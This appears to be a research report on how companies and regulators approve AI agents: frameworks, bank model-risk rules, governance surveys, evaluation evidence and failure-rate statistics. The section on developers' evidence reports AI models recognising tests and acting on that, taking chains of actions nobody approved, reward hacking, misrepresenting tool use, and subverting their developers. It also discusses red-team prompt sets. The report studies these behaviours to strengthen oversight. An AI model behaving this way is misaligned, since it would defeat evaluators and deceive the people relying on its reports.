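The Forum lists new tools, a new country, wider authority, incidents and gradual changes in behaviour as reasons to reopen an approval. A person should review every update. If the owner wants to give the agent more authority, the team has to produce the evidence specified in section E of the profile and collect new signatures. Retirement counts as a change too, since an agent that nobody uses may still hold working credentials.

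The weak point is deciding which changes need a new approval. The Forum asks the team to judge whether a change affects the agent's scope, authority, controls or testing. A new model clearly might, but a reworded instruction could also change which claims the refund agent rejects. The engineers who want the edit have a reason to call it minor. Requiring four signatures for any new wording would remove that temptation but delay many harmless corrections. The retailer could instead rerun a fixed set of past claims after every edit and call the approvers back only if the decisions change.

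### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government published guidance four months before the Forum's playbook. The digital ministry's launch statement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as the first comprehensive guide for companies on deploying agents responsibly. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework applies equally to organisations that build agents and those that buy them.

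The Singapore framework and the ACAP largely agree on substance. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, the first of the Singapore framework's four dimensions is to assess and bound the risks, which corresponds to the first sections of the ACAP. The Forum notes that both documents set different expectations depending on where an agent operates, especially when no single party controls identity and permissions. They differ mainly in form, as the ACAP is a record to complete, with named signatories and a test for finishing each section, while the Singapore framework gives recommendations and examples that a company has to turn into its own procedure.

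Singapore added most of the examples to its agentic AI governance framework in May 2026. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* (2026) reports more than ten case studies of real deployments. It also lists new advice on systems of several agents, agents from other companies and automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that more than 60 companies commented on the first version and that the case studies involve PwC, Tencent, Workday and Google.

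These are among the few public accounts of how companies apply such guidance to agents that went into use. The government chose them to illustrate particular recommendations, and several of the companies sell AI products or advice. The accounts can help a deployer design a procedure, but they can't show how often the same procedure would stop a bad agent, because they cover only agents that went ahead.

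### How banks approve models

Banks had a formal process for approving models long before they had agents. A bank may use a statistical model to estimate how likely a borrower is to default, and if the estimates are wrong, it will lend to the wrong people across thousands of loans. Model risk management is the set of controls against losses from such errors. American supervisors set out the standard version in 2011 and replaced it in April 2026.

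A bank begins by listing its models and ranking them by importance. In the version published by the Federal Reserve, the ranking depends on a model's purpose and the bank's exposure to it, and higher-ranked models receive more rigorous oversight. A sound model can still be risky if staff use it for the wrong job. Banks should also consider their models together, because several may rely on the same data or assumptions and fail at the same time. The Forum similarly worries that a flaw in one widely used model could affect every agent a company runs on it.

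Validators then check whether the model's theory and assumptions suit its purpose, and compare its predictions with what happened. Supervisors call the critical questioning they want "effective challenge". Under the 2011 guidance, banks often gave this work to a separate department. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, a consultancy's comparison of the old and new guidance, finds that the new guidance keeps the inventory but stresses the quality of validation more than strict organisational independence. This gives banks more freedom over where to place their validators, but makes it harder for an outsider to tell from an organisation chart whether anyone is really challenging the developers.

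The way banks validate models only partly suits agents. A validator can compare a model's forecasts of loan defaults with the defaults that later occur, but an agent that reads an email, looks up an account and makes a payment produces a chain of actions rather than a forecast. If the agent runs on another company's closed model, the validator also can't examine how the model works, so the bank has to rely more on tests of the whole agent and on limits to what it can do.

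### Whether the banking guidance covers agents

The American guidance on model risk, set out in the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The Office, which supervises national banks, issued the guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They promised to ask the industry about its use of AI, including agents. KPMG (2026) points out that supervisors may still criticise a bank whose poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

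In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework, which does cover agents. Its main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow. The OCC says a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework, and says that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text. Under the same principle this was a fairly low-risk use, because the AI could not publish anything.

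Morrison Foerster's summary describes an approval process much like the Forum's. A bank may document an agent's purpose, permissions and limits before deployment, keep a complete inventory of agents, give named people the authority to approve the agent at important stages, and reassess it after a material change. The framework distinguishes a person who approves each action beforehand from one who monitors the agent and can actually intervene. Under the framework, older principles of model validation may be useful, with the frequency and independence of validation adapted to systems that change quickly and do not always give the same answer.

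The OCC's framework for examining banks' use of super intelligence creates no new obligations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the agency does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners therefore have a list of questions about agents, but banks have no specific duty to prepare answers, though prudent banks will presumably do so.

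By June, regulators had begun asking about AI during routine bank examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), which cites Reuters. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and that in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. For now, a bank that wants to approve an agent has to work out its own validation standard, and may learn what an examiner thinks of that standard only after launch.

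### What surveys reveal about risk committees

Boards of directors rarely need to approve an individual agent. They set the organisation's attitude to risk and receive reports, while executives or a management committee decide on each proposal. Surveys cover boards more closely than the committees below them, and many come from firms that sell governance advice.

Few boards have a technology committee. *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026), by the consultancy PwC, reports that 17% of S&P 500 companies have one, up from 15% in 2021. At other companies, the full board may take the lead, while the audit committee handles AI risk and the compensation committee handles the effects on staff. Meta gave AI oversight to its Privacy and Product Compliance Committee, according to *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote.

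Boards are spending more time on AI. More than 62% of the public company directors surveyed for NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025) said they set aside time for the full board to discuss it. *Governance of AI* (Marks, Abrash and Probst, 2025) reports a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which 31% of respondents said AI was not on the board's agenda, down from 45% in the previous survey. Two-thirds said their boards did not know enough about AI.

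A board can discuss AI without overseeing it. The consultancy Grant Thornton (2026) asked 950 business leaders whether their boards had attended briefings on AI, set expectations for AI policy and made AI part of their regular oversight. Only 11% reported all three. The *AI Governance in Practice Report 2025* (2025) found that 77% of surveyed organisations were working on AI governance, but this work can go on for a long time before anyone has the power to stop a launch.

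Figures on rejected and bypassed projects are harder to find. In *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report* by Zapier, which sells automation software, 93% of leaders said governance constraints at least occasionally kept their organisations' AI projects out of production. "At least occasionally" could mean one project in a hundred or half of them. Practitioners were three times as likely as leaders to say that governance almost always blocks projects. They may see proposals that are dropped before reaching an executive, or they may resent the process more.

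In the same survey, 75% of practitioners said AI systems reach production through defined governance processes. The other 25% include people who said systems reach production by working around the constraints, but Zapier combined them with other respondents, so the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of AI systems bypass review. It also covers all AI systems, not only agents, and practitioners can report only the workarounds they know about. A company could get a better figure for itself by comparing the agents that hold credentials on its systems with the list its committee approved.

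## What evidence the decision-makers ask for

Published guidance calls for realistic tests, repeated runs, a trial in live conditions and monitoring after launch. Surveys find that practice falls well short of this. Many teams have no standard test and rely on people to check the agent's output.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that results from a controlled test may not carry over to live use, where users, instructions and operating conditions differ. It recommends field tests, monitoring after launch and a clear process for escalating failures, according to *Enterprise AI faces an evaluation gap*, an article by the technology services company Okoone.

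Okoone also cites Anthropic's distinction between an agent that can succeed at least once and one that succeeds on every attempt. Suppose the retailer's refund agent settles one kind of claim correctly nine times in ten, and its attempts are independent. In five attempts it will almost certainly succeed at least once, but the chance that it succeeds all five times is only 59%. A demonstration that stops at the first success is therefore little evidence of how reliably the agent will do a job it repeats thousands of times a month.

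### What teams report using

The most detailed account of practice comes from people who build agents. Besides their 20 interviews, Pan and colleagues collected 306 survey responses between July and October 2025. Their main results use only the 86 responses about agents in use or in pilots. Every question was optional, so most percentages are based on fewer than 86 responses.

| Finding | Who it rests on |
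|---|---|
| 74% use human checks to evaluate the agent | 31 survey respondents |
| 52% use another AI model as a judge | The same 31 |
| 42% use fixed rules | The same 31 |
| 68% of agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 60 survey respondents |
| 75% evaluate the agent without a benchmark | 20 interviewed teams |

The 74% represents 23 people. Pan and colleagues describe it as the share who depend primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could pick several methods, so strictly it is the share who use human evaluation at all. The interviews give some support to Pan and colleagues' description, because every interviewed team that used a model as a judge also had people review the output. Some teams sent experts the answers that the judge rated with least confidence and a random sample of the rest.

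Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark, which the survey defines as a fixed set of tasks with known correct answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring of the live agent, and A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Of the five teams with a benchmark, four had built it from existing material, such as support tickets and logs, and one had experts label the answers from scratch, which cost more.

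Teams had practical reasons for going without. Those in regulated fields often had no public data to test on, and collecting and labelling their own took months. Feedback can also be slow. A team can usually run software tests on a coding agent's work within minutes, but a team whose agent handles insurance approvals may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is late or someone loses money.

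Pan and colleagues recruited respondents through industry events, an online course and their own professional networks. Their main results exclude agents that never reached a pilot, so the survey can't show whether teams with better evidence made better launch decisions. Most respondents were also builders, who described the evidence available to approvers, and approvers may have asked for less than that.

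### How limits on autonomy stand in for proof

These practitioners most often cited reliability as their main difficulty, yet their agents were in use. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the restrictions teams put on the agents. A team that can't prove an agent is reliable in general can give it a job that requires less proof.

One way to limit errors is to keep the agent's job short. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step spoils the task, it will complete a ten-step task correctly about 90% of the time and a hundred-step task about 37% of the time. Real agents sometimes correct their mistakes, so success may fall more slowly than this. A person who steps in after ten steps can also catch an error before the agent builds on it. Nearly half of the agents in the survey took fewer than five steps before a person stepped in.

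Another way is to set the order of the steps in advance, as 16 of the 20 interviewed teams did. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It can vary how it does each step but can't reorder them, so testers can examine each step separately.

Teams also limited the damage a mistake could do. One agent investigates faults in a company's systems and writes a report for an engineer, but can't change the systems itself. Other agents work in a sandbox and must pass automatic checks before their changes reach the live system. Limits like these leave an approver with much less work. It might take thousands of trials to show that an agent will always choose the right repair, but an engineer can confirm that it has no permission to make repairs by inspecting the access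 settings.

These limits do not address some risks. An agent that can only read may still reveal what it has read, and 69% of the deployed agents in the survey retrieve confidential data. An engineer may also act on a mistaken report.

An organisation that wants to loosen an agent's limits may have a year of good results, but if an engineer approved every action, those results reflect the engineer's work as well as the agent's. To judge how the agent would do alone, the decision-makers need to know how often the engineer corrected it. They can know this only if somebody recorded the corrections from the start.

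### Young companies with little to show

Some companies have hardly any test results to show an approver. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies connected with a startup accelerator, out of 50 invited, in December 2025 and January 2026. Seven (25.9%) had no explicit criteria for evaluating their product. Nine relied on someone inspecting a small set of sample cases by hand, and only three had structured test sets that ran automatically. In 19 (70.4%), developers did the testing as a side task.

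Lu and colleagues also asked whether companies felt confident that a new version was better after they changed the model or its instructions. Seventeen (63%) reported low confidence and two reported none. This is a serious problem for any rule that requires a new approval after each change. The World Economic Forum wants a person to review every update, but the reviewer has little evidence to judge it by if nobody can compare the two versions.

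Seven companies reported high confidence, which Lu and colleagues link to having an established evaluation system. The sample is too small and too particular to represent companies in general, and a large bank presumably does better. It is more informative about suppliers, because most of these companies sell to other businesses. A buyer who assumes that the supplier has tested the agent thoroughly may be relying on tests that a developer ran in their spare time.

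### Changes that go live on automated tests alone

Some organisations are removing the person from the launch decision altogether. VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, surveyed companies in June 2026 about how they evaluate agents. The survey is the origin of a much-repeated figure that two-thirds of companies deploy agents without human review, which overstates what the companies said. According to VentureBeat, 34% already allowed fully automated deployment for low-risk agents, and another 33% were building systems to allow it within a year. (VentureBeat gives the total as 66%, presumably because of rounding.)

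The question was about who approves a change before it goes live. The 34% could therefore include both companies where an employee checks each payment the agent proposes and companies where nobody does.

Only 5% of respondents fully trusted the automated tests that would replace the human reviewer. Half had shipped an agent or a similar feature that passed their internal tests and then failed a customer, and a quarter had done so more than once. When asked why they distrusted automated evaluation, 29% said it did not reflect real outcomes, 21% said it was biased or inconsistent, and 18% said it did not explain its scores.

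Companies with at least 2,500 employees were somewhat more likely than smaller ones to be automating approval (70% against 64%) and to have had such a failure (54% against 48%). VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* reports 157 respondents, all from organisations with at least 100 employees, and notes that they selected themselves. Gaps of six points could easily arise by chance in a sample that small. Large companies probably also run more agents, so they have more chances of having at least one failure.

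VentureBeat repeated the survey in July. *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that the share of organisations with full trust in automated evaluation nearly tripled in a month, while the share that had seen an agent pass its tests and then fail a customer stayed just under half. The new trust came mainly from companies that had not yet had such a failure. Respondents were self-selected, so part of the increase may come from a change in who answered. Even if the increase is real, the failure rate gives no sign that the tests had improved, and companies with no failures so far may have launched fewer agents or missed failures that occurred.

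### The developer's file

Developers of frontier models collect more evidence than most deployers, much of it because they must find out whether the model will deceive its users, break out of restrictions or pursue something the users did not ask for. A retailer mainly wants to know whether the agent decides refunds correctly. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) divides the company's methods into fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing.

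OpenAI uses fixed tests to measure risks it already knows about. Their advantage is that a developer can give two models the same test, as OpenAI did to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor. OpenAI discusses two weaknesses of these tests. Their results may not hold outside the test (external validity), and a model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness).

Anthropic has published figures on the second problem. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong essay, examines those for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity review records of its behaviour in automated audits. A judge then scored each record from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in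 43% of the records, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The direction isn't obvious. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, in which case the results are too flattering. But it may also try something forbidden because it believes that nothing real is at stake, and then the results are too harsh. Without an estimate, an approver knows that the results need a correction but not which way to correct them.

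Monitoring can reveal problems that nobody had written a test for. OpenAI learned this from its long-running model, which sometimes took a series of actions that each looked acceptable but together produced a result no one would have approved. A test or monitor that examines one action at a time will miss such failures, so OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole run. The company also found that better results on the tests it wrote afterwards led to safer behaviour in use, but it published no figures for this.

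A drawback of live monitoring is that the model is already acting. Monitoring is useful as evidence before launch only if the developer first gives access to a few people and can stop the model quickly. It also depends on how well the monitor can interpret what it records, which is why Astra's less revealing written reasoning was a setback. OpenAI's category also includes simulations like the one it ran for Astra, which carry no risk of real damage.

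In adversarial auditing, investigators try to make the model misbehave. They can find failures in days that might take months to appear in ordinary use. A failure they find is strong evidence because others can often reproduce it. If they find nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on their skill, time and access.

*Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* gives a useful way to see what such a file leaves open. In it, Apollo Research lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about a model subverting its own developers:

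1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and attacks suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. The developer would detect reasoning aimed at it.

Fixed tests and audits mostly support the second claim. Monitoring supports the third, but only if the fourth is true. Supporting the first requires examining how the developer trained the model. A developer could therefore have a model with an excellent test record but lack good evidence for the other three claims.

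Outsiders have usually seen only part of this evidence. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, Apollo Research points out that outside testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. They could not have prevented incidents that began earlier, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and they learned little about the developer's monitors or its response to warning signs. Apollo is becoming an embedded evaluator itself, so it has an interest in this argument, but the point about timing holds regardless. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one attempt to give outsiders more access. For six weeks, staff from Transluce, a research organisation, are to work at OpenAI's offices and examine how well the company's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns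 a high score without doing what the task intended.

### What each kind of evidence can catch

A deployer rarely has the money or the need to reproduce a developer's file. It can choose from seven kinds of evidence, but the cheap ones tend to be the least closely related to the job the agent will do.

| Evidence | Cost to the deployer | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Low if someone else built it | Weak general ability | The organisation's own rules, data and systems |
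| Task test | Moderate to high, since experts must agree on the answers | Wrong decisions on familiar kinds of case | Situations that nobody put in the test |
| Red teaming (deliberate attacks) | High, since it needs skilled attackers | Ways to trick or misuse the agent | Everyday errors, and attacks that the team did not think of |
| Running beside staff | High, since staff still do all the work | Disagreements with staff on current cases | The effects of the agent's own actions |
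| Pilot | Moderate, plus the cost of real mistakes | Trouble with real users and live systems | Rare failures, and those that appear only at scale |
| Vendor assurance | Low | Known weaknesses in the model or product | The buyer's own tools, permissions and instructions |
| Business case | Low | Projects that would not repay their cost | Whether the agent is accurate or safe |

An agent's score on a general benchmark can differ considerably from its score on a particular task. For *AlphaEval*, Lu and colleagues built 94 tasks from the real work of seven companies and gave them to agents running on leading models of early 2026. The best combination of agent and model scored 64 out of 100. Average scores ranged from 62 in technology research to 30 in human resources, so a buyer who saw only the overall figure would have had a poor idea of how well an agent would screen job applicants. Developers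 have since released much stronger models, but a single average can still hide this kind of variation.

A task test also needs a sensible pass mark. In one of the human resources tasks, the agent reads 24 résumés and chooses six people for interview. It passes if its choices match the correct shortlist closely enough, counting both good candidates it missed and poor ones it included. If the correct shortlist also has six names, four matches are enough. An agent can therefore pass while rejecting a third of the people it should have chosen, which an employer may find unacceptable even if it is good enough for a research benchmark.

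The choice of cases matters just as much. When purchasing problems had no possible solution, the agents invented a compromise in most of their answers instead of reporting that the requirements conflicted. A test containing only solvable problems would not have revealed this. The retailer could make the same mistake by testing its refund agent on past claims that employees had settled, leaving out those they had passed to a manager because the rules didn't resolve them.

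An organisation can test an agent on the natural variety of new cases by running it beside staff. A retailer's refund agent, for example, would recommend a decision on each claim while employees decided as before. The retailer could then examine every disagreement, including those in which the employee was wrong. Only a pilot, in which the agent pays refunds itself, can show whether fraudsters learn to exploit it and how customers react to its explanations. If the payment system limits each refund to $100, a pilot of 500 refunds puts at most $50,000 at risk, which the finance director can approve in advance.

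Vendor assurance means the documents and promises that come with a product, such as a system card, a security certificate or a contract term. A promise about data may be worth having even though the buyer can't test it. Some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had contracts that prevented the model's developer from training on their users' data, including medical records. Test results are harder to rely on because they also depend on the software around the model. Lu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 in two commercial coding agents, and it scored 64 in Claude Code and 53 in Codex. A buyer could not have predicted this difference from test results for the model alone.

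### What is required, welcome and rarely requested

OpenAI requires the capabilities report, the safeguards report for a model that crosses a threshold, and the alignment evaluation before wide internal use of an Astra model. Deployers have no comparable shared minimum. The nearest to a common requirement is that a knowledgeable person has looked at the agent's work and found it good enough. The next most common is probably a reason to expect savings, since 80% of the practitioners who told Pan and colleagues why they built their agents named higher productivity. The evidence for those savings is often weaker than the expectation, because only 39% had compared their agent with the software or staff it was meant to improve on, and without that comparison an estimate of hours saved is a forecast.

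Benchmarks, automated judges and outside assessments are welcome when a team has them, but teams evidently launch agents without them. Security evidence deserves more weight than many teams give it. The practitioners whom Pan and colleagues interviewed prioritised output quality and tended to treat restrictions such as read-only access as sufficient security. That may be reasonable for an internal agent with few permissions, but it is a poor basis for approving an agent that reads messages from strangers and can send them money.

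Approvers seem to ask even less often for evidence that the tests work. VentureBeat's *Wall Street is debating the AI buildout. Enterprises just answered* reports that 23% of enterprises check the quality of live agents' answers in real time. Another 51% monitor only whether the system is running, which would not reveal that a refund agent was paying the wrong people. Without a record of live mistakes, a company can't find out whether agents with high test scores make fewer of them. VentureBeat advises companies to check this before they remove human review. The retailer could compare the test score of each version of its agent with the share of that version's refunds that employees later had to correct.

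## How much a clean test record can prove

Suppose the retailer tests its refund agent on 500 past claims and the agent decides every one correctly. An agent that gets one claim in 500 wrong on average has a 37% chance of producing a perfect record, so the record can't rule out that error rate, though it can rule out much higher ones.

### The rule of three

Let p be the agent's true failure rate, and assume the trials are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the others. The probability that the agent passes one trial is 1 − p, and the probability that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. Statisticians conventionally set the upper limit for p at the value that would give a clean record only 5% of the time, which they find by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05.

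Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. This gives the "rule of three", which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at roughly 3/n after n clean trials. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of research on robots, calculates it as 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50. The rule gives 15% and 6%, so it slightly overstates the bound for small samples.

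| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 20,000 monthly claims |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | About 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 120 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |

The refund agent's 500 clean trials are therefore compatible with as many as 120 failures a month. The agent may do much better, but the test can't show it. The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate above 0.6% would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.6%, because that chance also depends on how good such agents usually are.

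The retailer would need about 30,000 clean trials, or six weeks' worth of claims, to bound the failure rate at 1 in 10,000. At two minutes a claim, checking the results would take an employee 1,000 hours. A single failure in 500 trials would raise the bound to about 0.95%, or 190 failures a month. If the engineers fix the fault and rerun the same 500 claims, the agent will probably pass them all, but a fair test would need new claims because the engineers have adjusted the agent to the old ones.

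The same arithmetic applies to tests for dangerous behaviour. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a set of 520 harmful prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100 has only a 0.5% chance of answering all 520 safely. At one in 1,000 the chance is 59%, and at one in 10,000 it is 95%. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough to detect common harms but far too small to detect rare, catastrophic ones.

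The rule counts only failures that somebody notices. When a trial finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the retailer's checkers notice only half of the agent's wrong decisions, the bound after 500 apparently clean trials is 1.2%, double the original figure.

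### Succeeding every time

An agent may decide a claim correctly in the test and get the same claim wrong a week later. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring this with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of the same task, averaged over the tasks in the test. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every task has about a 66% chance (0.95^8) of succeeding in all eight of eight runs.

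To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times, count the successes, and calculate what share of the possible sets of k runs contains no failures. If an agent succeeds in nine out of ten runs, the estimate for k = 8 is 20%, because each set of eight leaves out two of the ten runs, and the failed run is one of those two in 20% of the sets.

The 66% is a worst case for an agent with an average success rate of 95%. Another agent with the same average might always succeed on 95 tasks out of 100 and always fail on the other five. Its pass^8 would also be 95%. The retailer would much prefer this agent, because it could identify the five difficult kinds of claim and send them to employees. Real agents fall between these extremes. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks in *τ-bench* in a single run and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally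 hard for it, its pass^8 would have been about 2%.

Newer models are far more accurate, but their results still vary from run to run. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. All 15 were inconsistent, often failing tasks they had shown they could do. In a customer service test from *τ-bench*, the newest models broke far fewer of the airline's rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. This is discouraging for a retailer that wants an agent to pay refunds.

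A score also depends on the answer key. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of that test's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. The automatic grading can also miss mistakes. It compares the final state of the airline's or shop's database with the correct one, so an agent can pass even if it processed a return without asking the customer to confirm.

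### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

A developer whose model will answer billions of queries can't run enough tests to find every rare failure. An ordinary test records only whether the model misbehaved. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, try to learn more from each test query. They estimate its "elicitation probability", the chance that the model misbehaves each time it receives that exact query. A request for instructions to make chlorine gas might draw a refusal in every test and still have a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding. They can measure this chance by running the query many times or, for a specific answer, by calculating that answer's probability directly from the model.

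Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. As the number of queries grows, the highest probability among them rises in a fairly regular way. In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10^−6), and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the probability will be about one in 460 for the worst query in 10,000 and about one in 60 for the worst in 100,000.

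Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities in the test. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Under extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, the points should often lie close to a straight line, so they extend that line to make the forecast.

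The researchers tested the method by generating up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances, making forecasts from a small part of them and comparing these with the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50, although many of the probabilities were so small that the absolute errors were tiny. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the average query.

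A forecast this rough is useful when the predicted risk is thousands of times lower than the acceptable level, but it can't settle a decision when the two are close. Jones and colleagues also assumed that queries after deployment would come from the same source as those in the test. They did not study attackers who change their approach in response to the model. The largest deployment they simulated was about a thousand times the size of the test.

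### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI has tried to make its tests resemble real use by basing them on past ChatGPT conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes the method. The company removes identifying details from the conversations, cuts each one off after a message from the user, and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The researchers fixed their final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before they looked at the results, and made the others in retrospect.

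The simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%). Each case was one kind of prohibited content in one release, and the 13 were those in which the actual rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much, so the result for all 27 cases, 20 of them correct (74%), better shows how far a launch committee could have relied on the simulation. OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, got 16 of the 27 right.

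Predicting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and live systems, which engineers may be able to reduce.

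For GPT-5.4, the simulation did about as well overall as assuming no change from the previous model. It came closer than this assumption for 11 of the 20 behaviours. It did better on large changes, which are the ones developers most need to be warned about, coming closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The method cannot detect every failure. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, yet a failure just below that rate could occur almost 5,000 times a day on a service that handles a billion messages daily. Past conversations also can't show how people will use a tool that didn't exist at the time. The simulation produces only one reply per conversation, so it may miss harm that develops over several exchanges, although longer simulations did not improve the forecasts much in early experiments. The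 model that grades the replies may also miss deception if the new model's written reasoning doesn't reveal it.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on other systems, and an unreleased model could damage live ones. Williams and colleagues tried the method on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used a coding agent, with another model imitating the responses of the agent's tools. They showed a model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. At first, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model more material, including the original session and a copy of the code, the figure rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

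### Unrepresentative and dependent cases

A clean record applies only to the kinds of case tested. If the retailer tests its agent on spring claims and launches it in December, the 0.6% bound applies only to spring claims. Kaur points out that a clean result sets no upper limit on failures in real use without some assumption linking the test to that use, because all the failures could occur in a kind of case the test left out. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. However, the real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the prompts represent real attacks.

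Williams and colleagues found that their forecasts were less accurate when they used less representative cases. Forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations were off by an average factor of 1.75, compared with 2.44 for forecasts from a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024.

Trials that closely resemble one another provide less information than their number suggests. Suppose the retailer's engineers write 20 refund scenarios and produce 25 variations of each, making 500 trials. If the agent handles one variation correctly, it will probably handle the others correctly too. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 500 trials are equivalent to about 147 independent ones. The bound rises from 0.6%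 to roughly 2%, or 400 failures a month. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the groups for a precise bound.

### Attackers who adapt

Unlike ordinary customers, a fraudster chooses claims to suit the agent's weaknesses and can repeat whatever works. If one unusual wording gets the agent to pay, the agent's low failure rate on ordinary claims offers no protection against someone who has found that wording.

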